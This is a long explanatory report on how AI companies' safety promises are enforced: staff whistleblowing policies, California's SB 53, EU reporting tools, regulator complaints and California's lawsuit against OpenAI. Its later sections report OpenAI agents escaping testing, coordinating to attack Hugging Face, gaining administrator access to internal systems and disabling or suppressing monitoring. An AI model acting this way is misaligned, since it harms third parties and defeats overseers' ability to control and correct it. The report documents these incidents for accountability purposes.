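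The officer who receives reports that Anthropic has broken the RSP also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it and approves releases. An employee who thinks a release broke the rules may therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. The alternative recipients and the requirement for a board member help, although the RSP does not require that member to be independent of management. Under the December version, reports of violations went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

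AIWI, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, called the policy partial because it covers only the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that test the company's models.

The RSP also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches. That promise alone may be hard to enforce because internal policies in the US generally create no legal rights unless they explicitly say so, as AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains. Standard employment contracts also usually leave management free to dismiss people.

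### What staff may say in public

A non-disparagement clause bars someone from criticising a company, often as a condition of a severance payment. In the RSP, Anthropic promises not to use such clauses in a way that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement with such a clause must leave the person free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. If the clause were secret, outsiders could mistake former employees' silence for satisfaction.

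The promise doesn't mention nondisclosure agreements, which protect confidential information. A former employee could presumably say that Anthropic had tested a model badly, but might not be free to publish the test results that prove it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements were unlawfully restrictive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing The Washington Post, reports their claim that the agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI published its first staff reporting policy that October.

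### OpenAI's policy compared with others

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than Anthropic's. It covers safety concerns and violations of law or company policy, and it applies to employees, contractors and interns. Staff can use an anonymous "Integrity Line", which dates to April 2024 according to the policy's web page. They may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI, and the policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline for reporting violations of SB 53. But the policy lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct.

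OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently, which creates a difficulty for someone reporting a broken safety commitment. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator to credible allegations and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, its compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The goal is to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

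OpenAI lists violations of its Preparedness Framework as safety concerns and counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who learns that OpenAI skipped a required test may not know whether this was intentional, yet that could determine whether OpenAI investigates. Anthropic's channel covers fewer subjects, but the company must investigate any report that it may have broken its safety policy.

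AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. It found that the policy at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had given OpenAI on the previous, three-page version. The policy still has no appeals process, and staff outside the EU cannot tell from it whether OpenAI needs their consent before revealing their identity.

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic similar average scores of 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 out of 10, but Google's and OpenAI's policies had different strengths. Google scored 10 for the range of people it protects but only 2 for making the policy easy for them to find, while OpenAI scored 3 for range and 10 for ease of finding. A policy is of limited use to a former contractor if it doesn't cover them or they can't find it. The institute made this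 comparison in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

Meta averaged 2.2 and xAI 1.0. xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, according to the survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In January 2026, AIWI still counted xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not published theirs.

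### Protection under SB 53

California law already protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to investigate. SB 53 greatly expanded what they can report, because a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own safety framework or misleads the public about following it. Any employee with reasonable cause to suspect either violation is protected when reporting it.

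The statute gives additional protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with power to deal with the problem.

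It is unclear which AI company employees SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition of a covered employee might include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of a company's safety team. The law generally does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. It also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

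Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. A National Law Review alert applies this duty to all frontier developers, but the text on FindLaw limits it to large ones. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports in its policy, although AIWI notes that the company may provide them in practice.

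If a company retaliates, a covered employee can sue. The employee first has to show that reporting probably contributed to the company's action, such as a dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. These rights are a greater deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

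When a company weakens a commitment, it can also weaken the protection of staff who object to what it does next. Suppose the invented chatbot company releases a model that scores 35% on the biological-weapons test while its framework sets a limit of 20%. Any employee who reports this to the attorney general is reporting a suspected violation of the law. If the company raises the limit to 40% before the release, there is no broken rule to report. Only a covered employee could then claim the additional protection, and would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe.

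SB 53 does not cover a company's promise to delete chats. But California's online privacy law prohibits some breaches of a posted privacy policy, so the older whistleblower law may protect an employee who reports that the company keeps "deleted" chats.

### The European channel

In late November 2025, the European Commission opened a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its eligible users, so it is open to many people whom SB 53 leaves out. Users can report anonymously and attach documents, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

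Reports go to the AI Office, which could make them useful for enforcing safety frameworks. Signatories to the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must give the office access to their frameworks, so it could compare an employee's account with the full text, including parts the public has never seen. But the reporting tool is for breaches of the AI Act, so breaking a promise that goes beyond the act's requirements would not qualify on that basis alone.

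Legal protection against retaliation for these reports began only on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the tool's first eight months, its users had to rely mainly on anonymity. EU whistleblower law can also protect someone who goes public, for example if an authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. California's SB 53 has no comparable provision.

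### Why these channels matter to users

Users depend on staff to report skipped tests and other failures that outsiders cannot see, but users have no access to the staff channels. Anthropic gives users an email address for safety problems and jailbreaks, but the RSP's rules on investigating reports and informing the board apply to reports from staff. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate EU complaint tool that anyone can use.

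Staff have reason to hesitate before reporting concerns, because they may face retaliation. AIWI cites SEC data in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This does not mean 95% of internal reports lead to retaliation, since most people report internally first. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done so. Because of the risk, AIWI advises people at AI companies to consult an independent lawyer before making a high-stakes report. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company discouraged staff from raising concerns.

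Users also learn very little about what the channels achieve. In October 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks. The lack of reports could mean that there was nothing to report, or that employees did not know about the channel or did not trust it. Anthropic's statement also covered only sabotage risks, so it would not have revealed the gap that existed in the company's bioweapon filters at the time.

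AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people face retaliation. A high proportion of anonymous reports, for instance, might be a sign that staff do not trust management. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its channel but not to publishing the results.

From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the disclosures from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The legislature exempted the disclosures themselves from public records requests and required the report to be anonymised and aggregated, so it may show that staff reported broken safety commitments without showing which companies broke them.

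## Complaints to regulators by users and watchdogs

People outside an AI company cannot use its staff channels, but they can complain to the company or to a public authority. Most authorities can choose whether to act on a complaint, and few have to tell the complainant what they decided.

### Where an outsider can complain

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Must it answer? | Possible remedy |
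| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's privacy contact | People whose data the company holds | Requests for access, correction or deletion | In the EU, within one month, or three for complex requests; in California, within 45 days, extendable once | The company hands over, corrects or deletes the data |
| The company's support desk | Anyone | Anything, including safety | Generally no | Whatever the company offers |
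| An EU data protection authority | People whose data is at issue, or a nonprofit acting for them | Breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, with news of progress or the outcome within three months | An order to comply, a ban, or a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| The FTC | Anyone | Deceptive and unfair practices | No | An order, sometimes with refunds |
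| California's attorney general | Anyone | SB 53, consumer and privacy law, and charities | No | A lawsuit for penalties or an injunction |
| California's privacy agency | Anyone | The state's main privacy act | Yes, if the complaint is sworn | An order and fines |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents under SB 53 | No | None of its own |
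| The EU AI Act's channels | Anyone, although only businesses that build on a model have an express right to complain to the AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act | No right to a decision | An order to fix the problem, or a fine |

California's privacy agency has an unusually strong duty to reply to complaints. If someone files a sworn complaint, the agency must tell them in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why, even if it does nothing. The FTC puts consumer reports in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, but it does not resolve individual cases.

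The Office of Emergency Services is a poor route for most safety complaints. It must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the person reporting must explain why the event meets the statute's narrow definition. The attorney general is a better choice because he can enforce the framework itself. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office encouraged anyone with information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, or similar ones, to use its public reporting page.

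The attorney general also supervises charities, which gives outsiders another way to complain about OpenAI. *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* asked him to investigate and to move the charitable assets it said were at stake to independent nonprofits. His October 2025 memorandum with OpenAI did not move the assets but set conditions on who controls the business.

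### A privacy complaint from start to finish

Suppose the invented chatbot company has its European headquarters in Ireland and promises to delete any conversation within 30 days of a request. A user in Madrid wants to delete a conversation about her divorce.

1. On January 12 she saves a dated copy of the privacy policy and asks the Internet Archive to capture the same page. She takes a screenshot of the conversation's title and date, deletes it, and keeps the confirmation.
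2. The 30 days end on February 11. On February 20 she asks the company's privacy contact for all the data it still holds from that conversation, including backups and copies set aside for safety review or training.
3. On March 18 the company sends a file containing two of her messages.
4. She replies the next day, quoting the 30-day promise and asking the company to erase the messages or name the exception it relies on. On March 27 it answers that it keeps some conversations "to improve our services".
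5. On April 2 she complains to Spain's data protection authority. She describes the events in date order, quotes the clause, and asks for deletion and an investigation into whether other users have the same problem.
6. The Spanish authority passes the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which normally leads on companies with their European headquarters there. The Irish authority may first try to broker a settlement.
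7. If she has heard nothing about progress or an outcome by July 2, she can go to court to make the authority deal with her complaint.

The evidence is simple, but she has to collect some of it before she knows she will need it.

| Document | What it helps to show |
| --- | --- |
| Dated copy of the policy, plus the archived copy | Which promise applied on January 12 |
| Screenshot and deletion confirmation | That the conversation existed and when she asked the company to delete it |
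| Any notice of a policy change | Whether the company changed the rule, when it told her, and whether the change covered older chats |
| Access request and the file the company sent | That the company still had her messages after the deadline |
| The company's reply of March 27 | That it had a chance to fix the problem, and what reason it gave |

The access request matters most because it can produce written evidence of conduct the user could not otherwise see. But it may fail. If the company had searched only its main servers and sent an empty file, the user would have had little to show the authority, which would then have had to use its own powers to inspect the company's records.

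A user who complains to a data protection authority that a company kept her messages longer than its privacy policy said it would does not need to prove that the policy was a contract. Under the GDPR, companies must tell people how long they keep their data, or how they decide, and must not keep it longer than necessary. Stating a false retention period can therefore be a violation. The company would have a much better defence if a court had ordered it to preserve her messages, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The authority could order deletion and fine the company, but she would probably have to sue for compensation.

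A user in California could collect the same evidence and send a sworn complaint to the state's privacy agency, with a copy to the attorney general. The agency would have to give her its reasons, but not by a fixed date.

### noyb's complaints about AI companies

noyb, the privacy group that commissioned the German survey about Meta, has complained to several European authorities about AI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the error. It could block the date from appearing, but only by also blocking other information about him. noyb also alleged that OpenAI had not properly answered his request for the data it held.

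The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI had recently established its European headquarters. The Irish authority received it in September. The following March, almost a year after noyb filed the complaint, the authority said it was still handling it, so the man had no decision about the incorrect date.

That same month, noyb helped a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complain to Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his children, mixing the story with correct details about his family and home town. By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. noyb directed this complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office did not make the relevant decisions. If the Norwegian authority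 accepted that argument, it could decide the case itself instead of waiting for Ireland.

Both complaints relied on the GDPR's accuracy rule, not on a promise by OpenAI. noyb's complaints about Meta came closer to enforcing an earlier promise. In 2024 Meta announced a new privacy policy that would let it train AI on years of Europeans' posts unless users objected. On June 6 noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, asking for urgent action before the policy took effect on June 26. Meta paused the plan on June 14 after discussions with the Irish authority.

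Meta paused its training only eight days after noyb complained, but noyb was not the only source of pressure. The Irish authority had been talking to the company before the complaints, and Britain's regulator had also raised concerns. Meta began the training in May 2025, with notices and a revised objection form. noyb and the regulators had delayed it by about 11 months and won European users somewhat better notice, but Meta still did not have to ask for their consent.

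### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. It acted on its own initiative rather than in response to a user complaint, after press reports and a security incident that had exposed some users' data. The case still shows how long a privacy dispute can take.

OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to training. The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had:

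- trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis;
- given people too little information about this;
- failed to notify the Garante of the security incident; and
- failed to check users' ages.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT uses data and how people can object. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, and appealed.

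In March 2026, a court in Rome ruled for OpenAI on appeal and annulled the decision that had fined it €15 million. The Garante can now appeal only to Italy's highest court, which reviews points of law. Citing the fine as proof that regulators can make AI companies pay is therefore misleading without mentioning the annulment. The temporary ban had more practical effect, because OpenAI changed its service within weeks to get the ban lifted.

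The Garante has acted quickly in other cases too. In January 2025, after a complaint by the consumer group Euroconsumers, it questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its chatbot's use of personal data. Two days after making its questions public, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it found the company's answers wholly inadequate.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

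A watchdog with a safety complaint has no personal data to request, so it has to compare the company's rules with what the company publishes about its models. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 based on such comparisons.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, treating it as "High" for cybersecurity. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its Preparedness Framework required.

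The disputed clause is in a table where OpenAI lists the risks of a model with High cybersecurity capability in one column and the safeguards in the next. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires High-standard protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. In the risks column, it describes a model that gets around OpenAI's own restrictions or monitoring, and states that this risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

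The clause therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, not its public release. A company could break it before releasing anything, or comply by restricting internal use and still release the model. Outsiders do not know exactly how widely OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, but the company's monitoring covered all internal use of its Codex coding product through standard tools, which suggests the use was substantial.

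OpenAI defended itself in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that tests and expert judgement supported this conclusion, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

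The system card also contains some of the best evidence for the Midas Project's case. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI therefore did not claim to have met the disputed standard, and the remaining question is whether the standard applied.

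According to the same document, US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. The testers were experts who had set the tasks, so this does not prove that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it is harder to be confident that the model lacked it.

OpenAI's reading fits the table's layout. The misalignment safeguards respond to the risk in the neighbouring column, which OpenAI describes as arising only in combination with autonomy. The column heading also calls the safeguards "guidelines". But the plain wording favours the Midas Project's reading. A separate row already covers models with both long-range autonomy and a High capability, so the cybersecurity clause would add little under OpenAI's reading.

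An earlier outside summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the clause "probably" required the safeguards. This suggests that the ambiguity was real, although the summary's interpretation is the one OpenAI now rejects. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous and criticised OpenAI for not updating it before the release. That is a strong point, because SB 53 would have let OpenAI add the words about autonomy first.

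OpenAI's defence became harder to use in July, when its models hacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston also thought a plain reading of the wording put them at the "Critical" level, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development. He conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because one test for that level requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

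OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached that level, but it promised a technical report after a review. The hack shows why the clause was important, but it does not settle the February dispute, which was about a different model.

### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53. The framework names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has three tiers of capability for each except manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet developed any.

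The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), published in September. It said OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and that the reports on these models had no sections on the four kinds of risk. Johnston argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules, but "you have to follow through with it".

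OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Unlike in February, it does not appear to have explained how it interpreted the disputed text.

The text gives OpenAI more room than the allegation suggests:

| What OpenAI wrote | What it supports |
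| --- | --- |
| It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI, which can argue that tiers were not always practicable |
| When deciding whether to accept a risk, it reviews the tiers for each kind | The Midas Project, because this has no such exception |
| It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch | Both, because it promises details but does not mention tiers |
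| Apart from self-improvement, the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory" | OpenAI, although it does not excuse leaving out the subject |

OpenAI did not publish the tiers, though it may have assigned them privately. For cyberattacks, the omission probably makes little practical difference because readers could work out the tier. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", and the Preparedness Framework's definition of that rating matches the description of tier 3 almost word for word.

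Loss of control is different because, as The Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of this risk as a whole, so readers cannot get the missing information there. Tier 2 covers a model that can reliably avoid detection, including by people monitoring its written reasoning. Many readers would want to know whether Astra had reached that tier, especially after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI also wrote without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made no such estimate for these models, that statement was false regardless of what "practicable" means.

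A complaint to the EU's AI Office might settle sooner whether OpenAI had assigned tiers without publishing them. OpenAI uses the same document as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must also give the office a detailed report on each covered model, which it could use to check.

### What the attorney general has done

In February, a representative of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing state laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, Bonta had not publicly ruled on either allegation.

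He has been more active on the hack. In September he opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng reported that month in *Rob Bonta* (2026). His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, which could include SB 53.

Bonta's November lawsuit was a response to the hack, not to the Midas Project's complaints. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, but no separate claim under SB 53. The lack of such a claim is only weak evidence that he rejected the Midas Project's allegations. He could be investigating them, or may have thought that a cyberattack on another company made a stronger first case than a missing number in a report. His office also told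 the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents. If the attorney general has trouble getting answers, a watchdog without his powers is unlikely to do better.

### Complaints to the FTC

Advocacy groups can ask the FTC to investigate a company by sending the agency a detailed complaint, which they usually make public. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. They relied partly on the companies' own terms. Character.AI prohibited characters from giving medical advice and Meta had a similar restriction, yet both hosted popular therapist characters. Some of these claimed to be licensed, and the groups reported that one gave a false licence number.

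The groups also compared the chatbots' statements to users with the companies' own. A chatbot might promise that a conversation was confidential while the privacy policy allowed the company to use it for other purposes. That argument fits the deception test well, because confidentiality is likely to matter to someone describing a mental illness. The argument about the terms is less direct, because a rule about what users may create is not clearly a promise to remove every character that breaks it.

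In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they enforced their own rules and terms, which was close to the groups' concern. But the FTC did not say the complaint had prompted the orders, which were part of a study and contained no accusations of lawbreaking.

In an earlier complaint, filed in March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy used OpenAI's own published account of GPT-4's risks to argue that the model was biased and unsafe. The group asked the FTC to stop further commercial releases. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, but releases continued. The public learned of the investigation that July only because The Washington Post obtained the agency's letter.

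By autumn 2026 the FTC was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were seeking information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack. A complaint about a broken safety promise may have a better chance while regulators are investigating the company, because they already have staff working on the subject and can add a question to an existing demand for information.

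### Speed, outcomes and feedback

| Case | First visible result | What happened to the complaint or allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| noyb on Meta's training plan | Meta paused after 8 days | The training began 11 months later |
| Euroconsumers on DeepSeek | Italian order within days | The authority restricted the service |
| noyb on ChatGPT's wrong birth date | Transfer to Ireland after about 5 months | Still open after 11 months |
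| Consumer Federation of America on therapist chatbots | FTC information orders after about 3 months | No public link between the complaint and the orders |
| Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI replied through the press within days | No public finding after 10 months |
| Midas Project on risk tiers | OpenAI replied through the press at once | No public finding after almost 3 months |

The two quickest results came from authorities that could stop something a company was doing or about to do. Deciding whether a company broke a rule in the past takes much longer, partly because the company can contest every step. A user who learns of a bad policy change before it takes effect should therefore complain immediately.

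None of these cases ended with an authority ruling that an AI company had broken its published commitment and ordering a remedy. But these were prominent cases, most brought by experienced organisations, and ordinary requests may succeed more often. A company that wrongly refuses to delete one person's chats may delete them once an authority contacts it, and the public would not hear about it.

The Midas Project got its quickest answers from OpenAI through journalists rather than the state. Publicity can force a company to explain how it interprets its own rules, which helps later complainants. It works less well for a user with a private problem, such as a divorce, because she may not want newspaper coverage and newspapers may not be interested in her case.

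European complainants have the strongest right to an update, but it doesn't entitle them to a quick decision. From April 2027, new EU rules on cross-border privacy cases will generally give the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with extra time for complex cases. California has set no comparable deadline for complaints about safety frameworks.

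## Lawsuits that use a company's own statements

A judge has to deal with a lawsuit unless the plaintiff drops it or the parties settle, whereas an authority can leave a complaint unanswered. Suing also lets a plaintiff demand internal documents and question executives under oath. By late 2026, states, families and campaign groups were quoting AI companies' own statements against them in court, though few of these cases had got beyond allegations and denials.

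### How a published statement becomes evidence

American courts usually let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. What the statements can prove depends on the legal claim.

| What the plaintiff uses the statement to show | Typical claim | What else the plaintiff needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company misled people | Deception or fraud | Evidence that the practice was different when the company made the statement |
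| The company knew about a danger | Negligence or public nuisance | Evidence that it acted unreasonably despite knowing |
| The company fell below its own standard | Negligence | Evidence that this caused the injury |
| The company took on a duty to protect someone | Negligent undertaking | Evidence that someone relied on it, or that carelessness increased the risk |
| The company accepted donations on certain terms | Breach of charitable trust | Definite terms, and a lawsuit filed in time |

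A company is not automatically negligent when it breaks its own safety rule. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court treated an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required, which a jury could weigh along with the other evidence. If breaking a rule were enough to prove negligence, a company with strict rules would be worse off than one with none.

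California does not let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to precautions that a company took after an injury, because companies might otherwise hesitate to take them. An AI company can therefore tighten a rule after a death without plaintiffs using the change to prove negligence. This protection does not cover a company that loosened a rule before the injury. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it also does not apply to strict product liability, which requires no proof of negligence.

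### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The case concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents hacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack, taking some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

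California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it was testing its models safely. The introduction summarises those assurances and contrasts them with OpenAI's conduct.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state summarises it | Conduct the state alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
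| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to stop them breaking out | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked another company |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with models |

The left-hand column gives the state's paraphrases, but a court will need OpenAI's actual words, with their dates and context. If OpenAI wrote "we test our models in isolated environments", the state can try to disprove that as a statement of fact. The attack would prove very little if OpenAI wrote that it was "working to strengthen isolation", because that is a goal. The state also has to show how readers would have understood the words. They might reasonably have taken "secure" to mean that OpenAI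 had taken serious precautions, or that no model could get out.

The state relies on at least one identifiable document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring the framework requires. The Midas Project had earlier made a similar complaint about missing safeguards, but for a different model. Breaking the framework would not in itself be deceptive, so the state would have to connect the breach to something OpenAI told the public, such as a claim that it was following the framework.

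Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI. After the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October, it also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this report and OpenAI's research from a month later showing that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

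These admissions are good evidence that the monitoring had gaps, but weaker evidence of deception, because OpenAI made them after the attack. Bonta needs to show that the company gave the public a rosier account before the attack, and preferably that it already knew about the gaps.

### The 80 losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK explains that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They might range from an agent contacting a website it should have left alone to the Hugging Face attack.

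The more serious known incidents include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The state also alleges that agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. Such an intrusion could undermine the monitoring, since whoever controls a system may be able to change its logs.

Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to give him the full list of incidents and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that "far more is required". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. The lawsuit lets Bonta ask a judge to order the company to produce specific records and to penalise it if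 it refuses.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions.

Agents are difficult to control, and Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they should not have. But this does not answer the deception claim against OpenAI, since a false statement about one company's monitoring is still false if its rivals have the same weakness. OpenAI's later improvements may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, though they do not show that its earlier statements were accurate.

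### Why California used general consumer law

The state makes two claims, under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The complaint's heading lists no claim under SB 53 or OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the attorney general.

SB 53 could still be the basis for an allegation of "unlawful" conduct, but it would have been a poor fit as a separate claim, because its framework rules cover only catastrophic risk and California had already said that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. Bonta would also have had to argue about the heavily qualified wording of OpenAI's compliance framework.

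Under the Unfair Competition Law, California's attorney general can sue over any misleading statement OpenAI made to the public, including a blog post, without showing that anyone lost money. He can also challenge unsafe testing even if OpenAI made no promises about it. The law lets a judge order changes to a company's practices, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines.

The memorandum, which sets no penalty for a breach, would have been harder to use, but one of Bonta's central allegations comes close to describing a violation of it. He says OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, while the memorandum requires the business's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. If documents from the lawsuit showed that directors had overruled a safety decision to protect revenue, he would have grounds for a separate dispute under the memorandum,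 but evidence of a careless culture among managers probably would not be enough.

The nuisance claim protects people who have never used ChatGPT. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safe roads or clean water. The state applies this to the security of computer systems. Bonta argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The claim doesn't require a misleading statement, but a company's statements can show what it knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

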